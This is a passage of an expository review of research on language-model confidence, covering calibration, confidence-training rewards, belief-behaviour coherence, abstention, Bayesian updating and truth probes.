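Refusals also complicate the comparison. Some models declined to quote copyrighted books, and the scoring treated each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which is penalized less than a confident mistake. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions. The test also uses only English multiple-choice questions and a single volunteer, and outsiders can't check the questions for errors because they are private. The 15 models tested don't include later ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

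### Comparing stated confidence with answer probabilities

Researchers who compare stated confidence with answer probabilities have reached conflicting conclusions. Kim and Kang suspected that some of the disagreement came from how those researchers measured the probabilities. An answer's probability depends on the text before it, which differs between studies.

To test this, they paired each of five open-weight models with each of four sets of questions, making 20 combinations. In each, they held fixed the model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgement of whether the answer was right, then measured the probability of that answer in different contexts. In one context the model saw only the question followed by "Answer:", and in another it saw the original prompt, which had asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right.

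The average answer probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. A likely reason is that a model may answer a bare question by starting a full sentence, but has few other ways to word its answer when asked for a short guess.

The ranking of the two methods often changed as well. The next table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| Measure of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
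|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Answer probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Answer probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

After the bare question, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on average than answer probabilities did, but after the original prompt it did worse. Average calibration errors were almost the same in both contexts, though they changed a lot for individual combinations. Answer probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt, so they were better calibrated after the bare question for models that were often wrong and after the original prompt for models that were often right.

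Kim and Kang measured the gap between the two methods in each combination. For calibration error, the gap averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and changing the context moved it by 0.287 on average. For AUROC, the gap averaged 0.145 after the bare question and moved by 0.189 on average. The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations under either measure, counting only changes unlikely to be due to chance.

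Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to put answer probabilities slightly ahead on AUROC. The better method did not clearly change for any combination between that prompt and the original one. The bare question therefore seems to be the unusual case, and a comparison that uses it may underrate answer probabilities. The shift also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

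### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers normally gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets the same reward whether it says it is 60% or 99% sure, so this training doesn't discourage it from always sounding certain.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the formula. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, then

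$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

The model earns a point for being right and loses the Brier score for that answer. With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, this is highest when *c* equals *p*, and the expected reward is then *p*².

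The first term keeps the model trying to answer correctly. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, a model could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score every time. Under RLCR, the same response earns 0, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right can earn 0.49 on average.

In practice, the reward gives feedback only on the confidence figures that a model states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three models before this kind of training. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, and most of the wrong answers also had high figures. They prove that the training signal for each figure is limited by how often the model states it. If a model states 95% in 99 out of 100 replies, training does very little to move it away from 95%, even if that figure is far too high.

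They then trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The few confidence values it stated most often had moved closer to its average accuracy, but it was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its confidence also changed little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

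To fix this, Wang and colleagues show the model a wide range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the share of answers that were right and its own score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3, so the average is still 0.6. The model learns to state these targets but learns the reasoning only from right answers. They report that this improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 sets of test questions.

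The choice of target matters because a model trained to state its confidence repeats the target's errors. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-14B trained to state different targets, including a probe's reading of the network and the share of repeated answers that agreed. On 13.4% of the questions, the probe's reading was much higher than the share that agreed. On those questions, the share underestimated accuracy by 0.38, and the model trained on it also underestimated accuracy. The probe's readings and the confidence stated by the model trained on them stayed close to the true accuracy.

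### What the trained confidence follows

A model could become better calibrated by learning to recognise its mistakes, or by learning to report how strongly it favours an answer, which usually correlates with being right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish between these.

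Researchers trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine or arithmetic. The target for each question was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. The researchers trained a probe along with each model and read the prediction from the probe before any answer. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the confidence that a model states in a reply.

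Before training, the models wrote their confidence as a number, which was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics held out from training. Some of this improvement may come from switching from written numbers to the probe.

Yax and colleagues compared the readings with a measure they call output consistency. If *H* is the entropy of the probabilities that a model gives to *m* options, then

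$$\text{output consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln m}$$

Output consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives all the probability to one. Like semantic confidence, it doesn't depend on which answer is right. Suppose there are four possible years for the treaty, including the correct one, 1687, and the model gives 0.97 to 1678 and 0.01 to each of the others. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01 and its output consistency is 0.88. A model that can detect its error should report a confidence close to 0.01, while one that reports only how concentrated its probabilities are should report a confidence close to 0.88.

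The result depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. On the arithmetic tests, which closely resembled the training problems, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On the medical tests, which covered topics left out of the training, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

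The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency on questions about science or medicine. The same pattern appeared across more than 38,000 individual test questions. The less a question resembled the closest training questions, the more the trained confidence tended to follow consistency rather than accuracy.

This matters most for confident errors. Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose a wrong option on many of the medical questions, so its accuracy on them was close to zero. Its trained confidence was still high on many of these questions, and it never fell below the 25% expected from guessing. If a model has learned the wrong date for the treaty and gives it every time, training of this kind will probably leave it confident in that date unless the training included similar questions. Asking the model how sure it is then misses the same errors that repeating the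 question misses. Such errors can make up a substantial share of the total. In the small study by Meyer and colleagues, all three further answers agreed with the wrong one in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

Yax and colleagues explain the result by noting that a model has no direct access to the truth. Its training text contains falsehoods, and it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. The network shows how settled an answer is on any subject, but the model can learn how often it is right about ophthalmology only from its results on ophthalmology questions, much as an outside observer would.

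An outsider therefore needs to know which questions the developer used to train the model's confidence. A chatbot may be well calibrated on a public trivia test because it was trained on very similar questions, and she can't rule this out if the developer hasn't disclosed the training questions. She could then infer little from the test result about the chatbot's confidence in treaty dates.

Other models might do better than those in the study. Yax and colleagues used small, compressed models and didn't let them reason before answering. A large model that can check a date against other facts before answering might avoid a mistake that it would otherwise repeat. The test also covered only multiple-choice questions.

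### What models can report about themselves

Users also ask chatbots which version they are, how capable they are and when their training data ends. Most of a model's training text was written before the model existed, so it can't learn its own name or test results from that text. It has to get them from post-training or the prompt, or work them out.

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, put such questions to recent Claude and OpenAI models in December 2026 and labels the findings as quick experimental results. The models received no system prompt and had to say which model they thought they were, with the option of giving several weighted guesses. They identified with the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but didn't know their version or their tier (for example Haiku, Sonnet or Opus). In an ordinary chat, the system prompt supplies this information, so a correct answer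 there shows only that the model can read its prompt.

The models also estimated their own ability poorly, and recent ones tended to underestimate it. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 estimated similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Variengien then gave models web access and programming tools so that they could test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came when a model worked out its knowledge cutoff and assumed it was a model released after that date.

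Variengien suggests that models' estimates of their own abilities may depend more on descriptions of earlier chatbots in their training text than on their own performance. That would explain why recent models underestimate themselves, although the quick experiments don't establish the cause. If Variengien is right, a model's general claim to be good or bad at history is poor evidence of how accurate its history answers are.

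What a model reports as its knowledge cutoff matters to anyone who uses it to "predict" past events. In financial backtesting, for example, researchers try a trading strategy on old data to see how it would have performed. If the model's training data includes what happened to the market, the model may recall the outcome while appearing to forecast it. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests whether models can report which dated facts they know. If a model understates its knowledge, researchers who rely on its reports to choose events outside its training data will include some whose outcomes it can already give.

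## Whether models act on what they appear to believe

A model's stated confidence means more if it matches what the model does. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely should accept a bet that wins one point if it happens and loses one if it doesn't, because she would gain 0.2 points on average. She should refuse a bet that wins one point but loses two, because she would lose 0.2 points on average. If she accepts both or refuses both, either she doesn't think the event is 60% likely or something else, such as a dislike of risk, is affecting her choices.

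Researchers can ask a chatbot to make choices and check whether they fit the probabilities it states, even though it can't spend any winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted for that reason that bets could reveal its beliefs.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran this check on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the game cases, it read part of a transcript of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the survey cases, it read about two versions of a social science survey experiment and judged whether the first would produce the higher average result.

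Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to give the likelihood of the event as a number, a range or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In one, it had to make a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example, one version of a problem was an instruction to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In the third, the model could take a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. To get the best average result, the model should say yes in all three versions when the probability of disease is above 20%.

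If a model has something like a credence, one number per case should account for all its answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number *z* and let it run from 0 to 1. For each yes-or-no prompt *j*, they assume that

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here *P* is the probability that the model says yes. *α* and *β* are the same for every case and describe how the model acts on its belief under that prompt. Because *β* must be positive, a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. If *β* is 2 and the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is 0.2, it will recommend screening about 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1 and about 88% of the time when *z* is 0.4. A larger *β* makes the switch from no to yes more abrupt. The model's stated probabilities vary around *z*, which fixes the scale of *z*.

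The test is informative only if the formula is this simple, because with complicated enough curves a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour, coherent or not.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *α* and *β* from some of the cases. In the remaining cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower.

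The harder test was to predict answers to a kind of prompt not used to fit the formula, such as bets, or answers in a new area. These predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second number per case or allowing more flexible curves made no detectable difference.

Stated probabilities were a fairly good measure of the inferred belief. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance accuracy obtained from all the model's other answers. This is compatible with the poor results for stated confidence on other tests, because Smolin and Wilder asked about outside events and put the evidence in the prompt, while those tests asked how likely the model's own answer was to be right. A stated probability can also predict what a model will do without matching how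 often the event happens.

Weaker models responded differently to equivalent prompts, often needing a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form. Such a model might call an event 60% likely and still refuse a bet that wins two points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models compared on this point, came closest to the instructed thresholds, and its decisions differed little across the three forms. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, since their answers rise and fall together, but may not hold them as probabilities.

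An inferred belief can also change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate lines of reasoning for each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each line. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. Answers given after one line still helped predict answers given after another, though usually less well than answers from the same line did. This fits the idea that a model starts every conversation with a similar belief, set by its weights, which can then change during the conversation.

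### What predictable behaviour leaves open

A model's answers can be coherent but wrong. If a model mistakenly treats slim patients as safe from kidney disease, it can give them low probabilities, decline to screen them and refuse the bets, and its answers will fit the formula perfectly. The concordance index only compares a model's answers with each other, so a high score is no evidence of calibration.

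Predictability doesn't settle what belief is, either. A simple risk calculator that adds up points for age and blood pressure and compares the total with a threshold could also pass this test. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Interpretationists, who attribute beliefs when doing so predicts behaviour well, have more reason to treat the results as evidence of belief.

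The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a strong model could write down an estimate each time and apply the instruction to it. That would show skill with decision rules as much as a stable belief. Every case involved a single decision about a yes-or-no question, so the results may not extend to an agent that works on a task for hours.

### Whether confidence drives the decision to answer

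A model's confidence can predict its choices without causing them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests whether confidence affects a model's choice to answer or abstain. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, had four phases and used SimpleQA questions with four options each. The main results are for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

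In Phase 1, GPT-4o had to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers took its confidence from its output probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. In Phase 2, it saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which it chose 56.6% of the time. Its Phase 1 confidence predicted which questions it abstained on. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. That threshold would suit a test that gives one point for a right answer and deducts a little over three for a wrong one. Confidence had about ten times as much effect on whether it abstained as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text.

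Yet abstaining on 57% of the questions raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's remaining answers only to 69.1%. Its confidence had separated right answers from wrong ones well on the other questions, with an AUROC of 0.90, so abstaining where it was least confident should have removed most of the errors. Confidence clearly affected whether the model abstained, but other factors also had a large effect.

In Phase 3, the researchers changed the model's confidence directly, using Gemma 3 27B because its weights are open. They took its average internal activity on 25 questions it answered with high confidence and subtracted the average on 25 it answered with low confidence. They then added this difference to, or subtracted it from, the model's activity on 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of these questions. It abstained on 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence and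 on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Between those extremes, the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the additional answers were right about half the time.

This is good evidence that something inside the network controls abstention, but that signal may not be an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. The researchers chose the 50 questions by measuring how far the model's best answer was ahead of the option to abstain, so the difference in activity might represent readiness to answer. Their analysis attributed about 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstaining to the real answers. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so such a shift is nearly the same thing as abstaining less. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) draws a similar distinction for the confidence that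 models report.

In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold.

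Kumaran and colleagues separately asked four models to state their confidence. In all four, stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after the researchers accounted for output probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's choice to answer can thus reflect a self-assessment that is a poor guide to its accuracy. All four are older models that had to reply with a single digit and no reasoning, and the researchers leave open whether the findings apply to models that reason first.

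### Probabilities that don't fit together

Even if a model acts on its probabilities, those probabilities may contradict one another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a standard example of why this matters. Suppose exactly one of two events will happen, and an agent gives one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. The agent should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first happens, and 50 cents for the same kind of ticket on the second. If it buys both, it spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whichever event happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever an agent's probabilities break the basic axioms of probability.

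People break these axioms too. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Recent models seldom do this. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made the error on 50 English items, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. The same models did much worse on dose-response questions, where probabilities should move in one direction as the dose increases, and got the order backwards in 28% to 33% of cases.

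Textbook errors are also easy to avoid for a model that has read the textbooks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a less familiar test based on the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Suppose a model is given a chronicler's record and gives a probability of 0.7 that he is careful. It also gives a probability that his date for a treaty is correct, which is 0.9 if he is careful and 0.5 if he is careless. The probability that the date is correct should therefore be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model gives 0.9 when asked directly, its probabilities are inconsistent.

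Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities in separate conversations and measured the gap between them in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also reworded some questions to estimate how much of the gap persists across wordings. This estimate weights large gaps more heavily and uses fewer questions, so it can exceed the average gap.

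| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The persistent gaps for Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GLM 5.3 could be zero, given the margin of error. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly vary with the wording, so averaging several replies would help, while Gemini's contradictions tend to remain even after averaging. All seven models were nearly coherent on artificial problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest for linked claims whose evidence was described only in words, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

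This check is useful to outsiders because they don't need to know the right answers. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, since two very different estimates of the same probability can't both be close to the truth. But a small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a large one doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the gap was large, Gemini's direct answers were usually further from the truth than the figures calculated from its other answers, while the reverse was true for Claude Haiku 5.5.

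### Responses to evidence

To be coherent over time, a model that learns something must change its probabilities by the amount Bayes' theorem gives. If a historian thinks a treaty is equally likely to date from 1687 or 1678, then finds a letter that is four times as likely to exist if the date is 1687, her credence in 1687 should rise from 50% to 80%.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested how GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o responded to different kinds of evidence. Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. An irrelevant passage should have changed neither, but on science questions it lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%, a drop of 14 points in each. With conflicting evidence on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o did better on these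 problems, as its confidence fell from 92% to 88%.

The researchers also supplied "coincidental" evidence, such as faulty working that happened to end in the right answer. On the mathematics problems, this raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence to 99%, almost as high as with correct working, but lowered GPT-4o's to 83%. A model that can't distinguish correct working from faulty working that reaches the right answer will be as confident in a poorly founded belief as in a well-founded one.

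Both of these models are old. Filbry and colleagues tested updating on newer ones, using invented protein classes and experiments so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Models generally broke Bayes' theorem when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly, and when they could run code, they came close on problems that have no exact formula. So they can update correctly when given a well-defined problem, but a user who pastes in a misleading web page isn't giving them one. More reasoning doesn't always help, either. In Potash's study, the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, far fewer than several less coherent ones.

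*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truly hold beliefs, and act on them, even if those beliefs don't form a consistent set of probabilities.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

Incoherence counts as a fault only if a model is supposed to be coherent. *Are language models rational?* argues that a base model, like a toaster, isn't irrational for lacking coherent beliefs, because its task is to match its training text, which is full of contradictions. But if a model has been trained further to be truthful, contradictory beliefs are a fault, because they can't all be true. The paper concedes that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true, which may weaken the training's connection to truth.

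The same argument extends to credences. Suppose a model gives both a claim and its denial a credence of 0.6. Whichever is true, the squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50 in either case, so switching to them would guarantee a better Brier score without any new information. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the probability axioms, there are others that score better whatever is true.

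To apply this to a model, the paper defines the model's credence by rescaling the probabilities of replies that agree and disagree with a claim so that they sum to 1. Keeling and Street faulted this method for discarding hedged answers. If agreeing replies have a total probability of 0.72 and disagreeing replies 0.08, the credence is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. The definition also fails for a model that lies.

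According to the paper, Bayes' theorem doesn't yet set a standard for language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for them. This argument is less convincing for a chatbot that reads documents and search results during a conversation, because it can use them much as a person uses testimony.

Undisclosed training data makes incoherence harder to interpret. A model tuned for truthfulness still reflects the contradictory text it learned from, so when it assigns a probability above 50% to both a claim and its denial, it may be reasoning badly or reproducing a disagreement in that text. The paper proposes to distinguish these causes by training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. In early results from such work, the models' internal probabilities followed the amount of contradiction in the text. An outsider who finds the same fault in a commercial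 chatbot can't check it against the amount of contradiction in the training data.

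## Measurements inside the network

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from what models write or the probabilities of what they might write. Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can also record its internal activity as it produces an answer. As a network processes the sentence "The two states signed the treaty in 1687", each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. If a pattern in those numbers separates true claims from false ones, it might reveal what the model treats as true even when it writes something else.

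### How a probe works

To build a probe for truth, a researcher starts with sentences that nobody disputes, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Japan" (false). She runs each one through the network and saves the numbers from one layer, usually at the last token, because that position can draw on all the earlier ones. She then trains a small classifier on the saved numbers and the true-or-false labels. The classifier never sees the sentences themselves. The most common kind, a linear probe, calculates

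$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers from the network. Training adjusts *b* and the weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, but does not change the network. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the further a sentence's activity lies along it, the higher the probability the probe gives that the sentence is true. Finally, she tests the probe on new sentences.

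The sentences used to test a probe have to be different enough from those used to train it. A probe trained on "Paris is in France" may pass a test on "Paris is a French city" just because the two sentences produce similar activity. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a small study of whether the open-weight model Gemma 3 4B registers contradictions, guarded against this by keeping each family of related sentences wholly in the training set or wholly in the test set. Lee wrote 17 families of five sentences. Each family had a contradictory, paradoxical or puzzling statement, three rewordings of it, and a sensible counterpart. One family contrasted an object that is entirely red and not red with one that is red on one side only.

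The probe told sensible statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 0.79, where guessing would score 0.50. Classifiers that saw only the length of the prompt or the words of the statement scored at most 0.54, and the model's written verdicts scored only 0.67. Lee tried 35 depths in the network, and the best of 35 will look good partly by luck, but the probe's best result remained significant after a correction for that. However, all the sensible statements were written as counterparts to the others, so the probe may have picked up something else they had in common.

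Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in the network. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers have to change the activity along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes accordingly, as they did with Othello-GPT.

A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that a linear probe correctly predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer on a multiple-choice test 32% of the time, while a more flexible probe did so 88% of the time. The information was there, but not in a form the linear probe could read.

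### Early truth probes

The first probes for truth looked promising. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements such as "Penguins can fly" and reported high accuracy on new ones. Burns and colleagues had already tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method relied on the fact that exactly one of a claim and its denial is true. They ran both versions through the network and trained a probe to make this quantity small:

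$$\bigl(p_+ - (1 - p_-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The probe gives the claim a probability of *p*₊ and the denial a probability of *p*₋. The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't sum to 1, and the second penalises giving both versions 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both scores 1.45. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the score, so someone still has to work out whether a high probability means "true" or "false".

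Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods on a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. Azaria and Mitchell's statements had included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some training on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. The method without labels also failed on negated sentences.

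They argued that the second method would have been unreliable even without this failure, because properties other than truth fit its rule. For many claims, for example, "true in the Sherlock Holmes stories" applies to either the claim or its denial, but not both. A probe that tracked this property would score as well as one that tracked truth.

Later research suggests why negation caused so much trouble. Bürger and colleagues, as described in Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), found two truth-related directions instead of one. Activity along the first separates true sentences from false ones in general, while activity along the second depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Suppose a true sentence scores +1 on both directions and a false one −1 on both, except that a negation reverses the second score. The two scores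 are identical on sentences without negations, so a probe trained only on those may add them together. On negated sentences the scores then cancel out, and the probe does no better than chance.

Newer probes do better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that read layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous statements. The overview infers that a model that answers incorrectly may still have determined the truth at an earlier layer. That is possible, but success on unambiguous statements is weak evidence that it happens when the model gets the date of an obscure treaty wrong.

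Undisclosed training data makes these results harder to interpret, because a probe meant to detect truth may instead detect whether a sentence resembles the model's training data. "Paris is in France" presumably appears in far more texts than "Paris is in Japan". Someone with access to the training data could test the probe on rare truths and common falsehoods. An outsider can try well-known misconceptions, but on most subjects would have to guess which falsehoods were common in that data.

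### Tests of the four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded from these failures that neither accuracy nor coherence alone could identify a belief, so they also required uniformity and use. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions. They applied linear probes to the main stream of activity that runs through the network's layers and to single attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

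Mendozza and Søgaard found strong evidence of accuracy in large models. They also found evidence of use, since pushing a model's activity along a probe's direction reliably changed what the model did next. Coherence was only moderate across models. For uniformity, probes trained on varied data identified truth directions that stayed consistent across subjects. The results for single attention heads were particularly encouraging. They conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have beliefs. One such account is minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play a simple version of belief's usual role.

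These results improve considerably on the early probes, but each has limits. We can measure a probe's accuracy only on settled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a test set can't include "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although people want to know whether a model represents such claims as true. Even if a probe passes every available test, we can't check its accuracy on the questions that matter most.

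The evidence for use shows that activity along the probe's direction can affect the output, but not how much the network relies on that direction when nobody interferes. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies the same four conditions to emotions in language models, says this kind of evidence shows only a weak form of use, because a state can influence behaviour without playing the full role of an emotion. A state can likewise influence behaviour without playing the full role of a belief.

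Herrmann and Levinstein ask only that a model's beliefs be coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful, so moderate coherence may suffice. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured models' beliefs and conditional probabilities on factual subjects and found that they seldom fitted together exactly, but that most needed only modest adjustment to become coherent.

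The result on uniformity depends on training the probe on varied data. If a probe needs examples from many subjects before it works across subjects, it may not work on a subject missing from its training data. A researcher who wants to read a model's beliefs about seventeenth-century treaties would first have to test the probe on treaties whose dates she already knows.

### Hidden knowledge

A probe can also compare possible answers to a single question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this to ask whether models know more than their output probabilities show. They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which a right answer ranks above a wrong one:

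$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

The score can come from output probabilities or from internal activity. When *K* is 1, every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and the researchers say the model knows the fact perfectly. If *K* is higher with internal activity than with output probabilities, the model has hidden knowledge.

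They tested three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. If the correct answer from their database wasn't among these, they added it. Another model marked each answer as right or wrong. The internal score came from a linear probe on the network's activity after the question and a proposed answer. The output scores were the answer's probability, a version adjusted for its length, and P(True), the probability the model gives that the answer is correct when prompted to judge it.

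The table shows one question put to Gemma 2 9B about which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Proposed answer | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
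| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Comparing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Answer probabilities rank three pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. By this definition, Gemma knows perfectly who makes the bus, yet it will answer "BMW" about three times in four. The probe's figures are not calibrated, though. It gives even the best answer less than 50%, so a 50% cutoff would reject every answer.

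The probe's average *K* was higher than that of every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap between the probe and the best output score averaged 40%. The gap would be that size if, for example, the probe ranked 70% of the pairs correctly and the best output score ranked 50%. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output score, and it accounts for most of Llama's small gap. These results suggest that the models can be better at recognising a right answer than at producing one.

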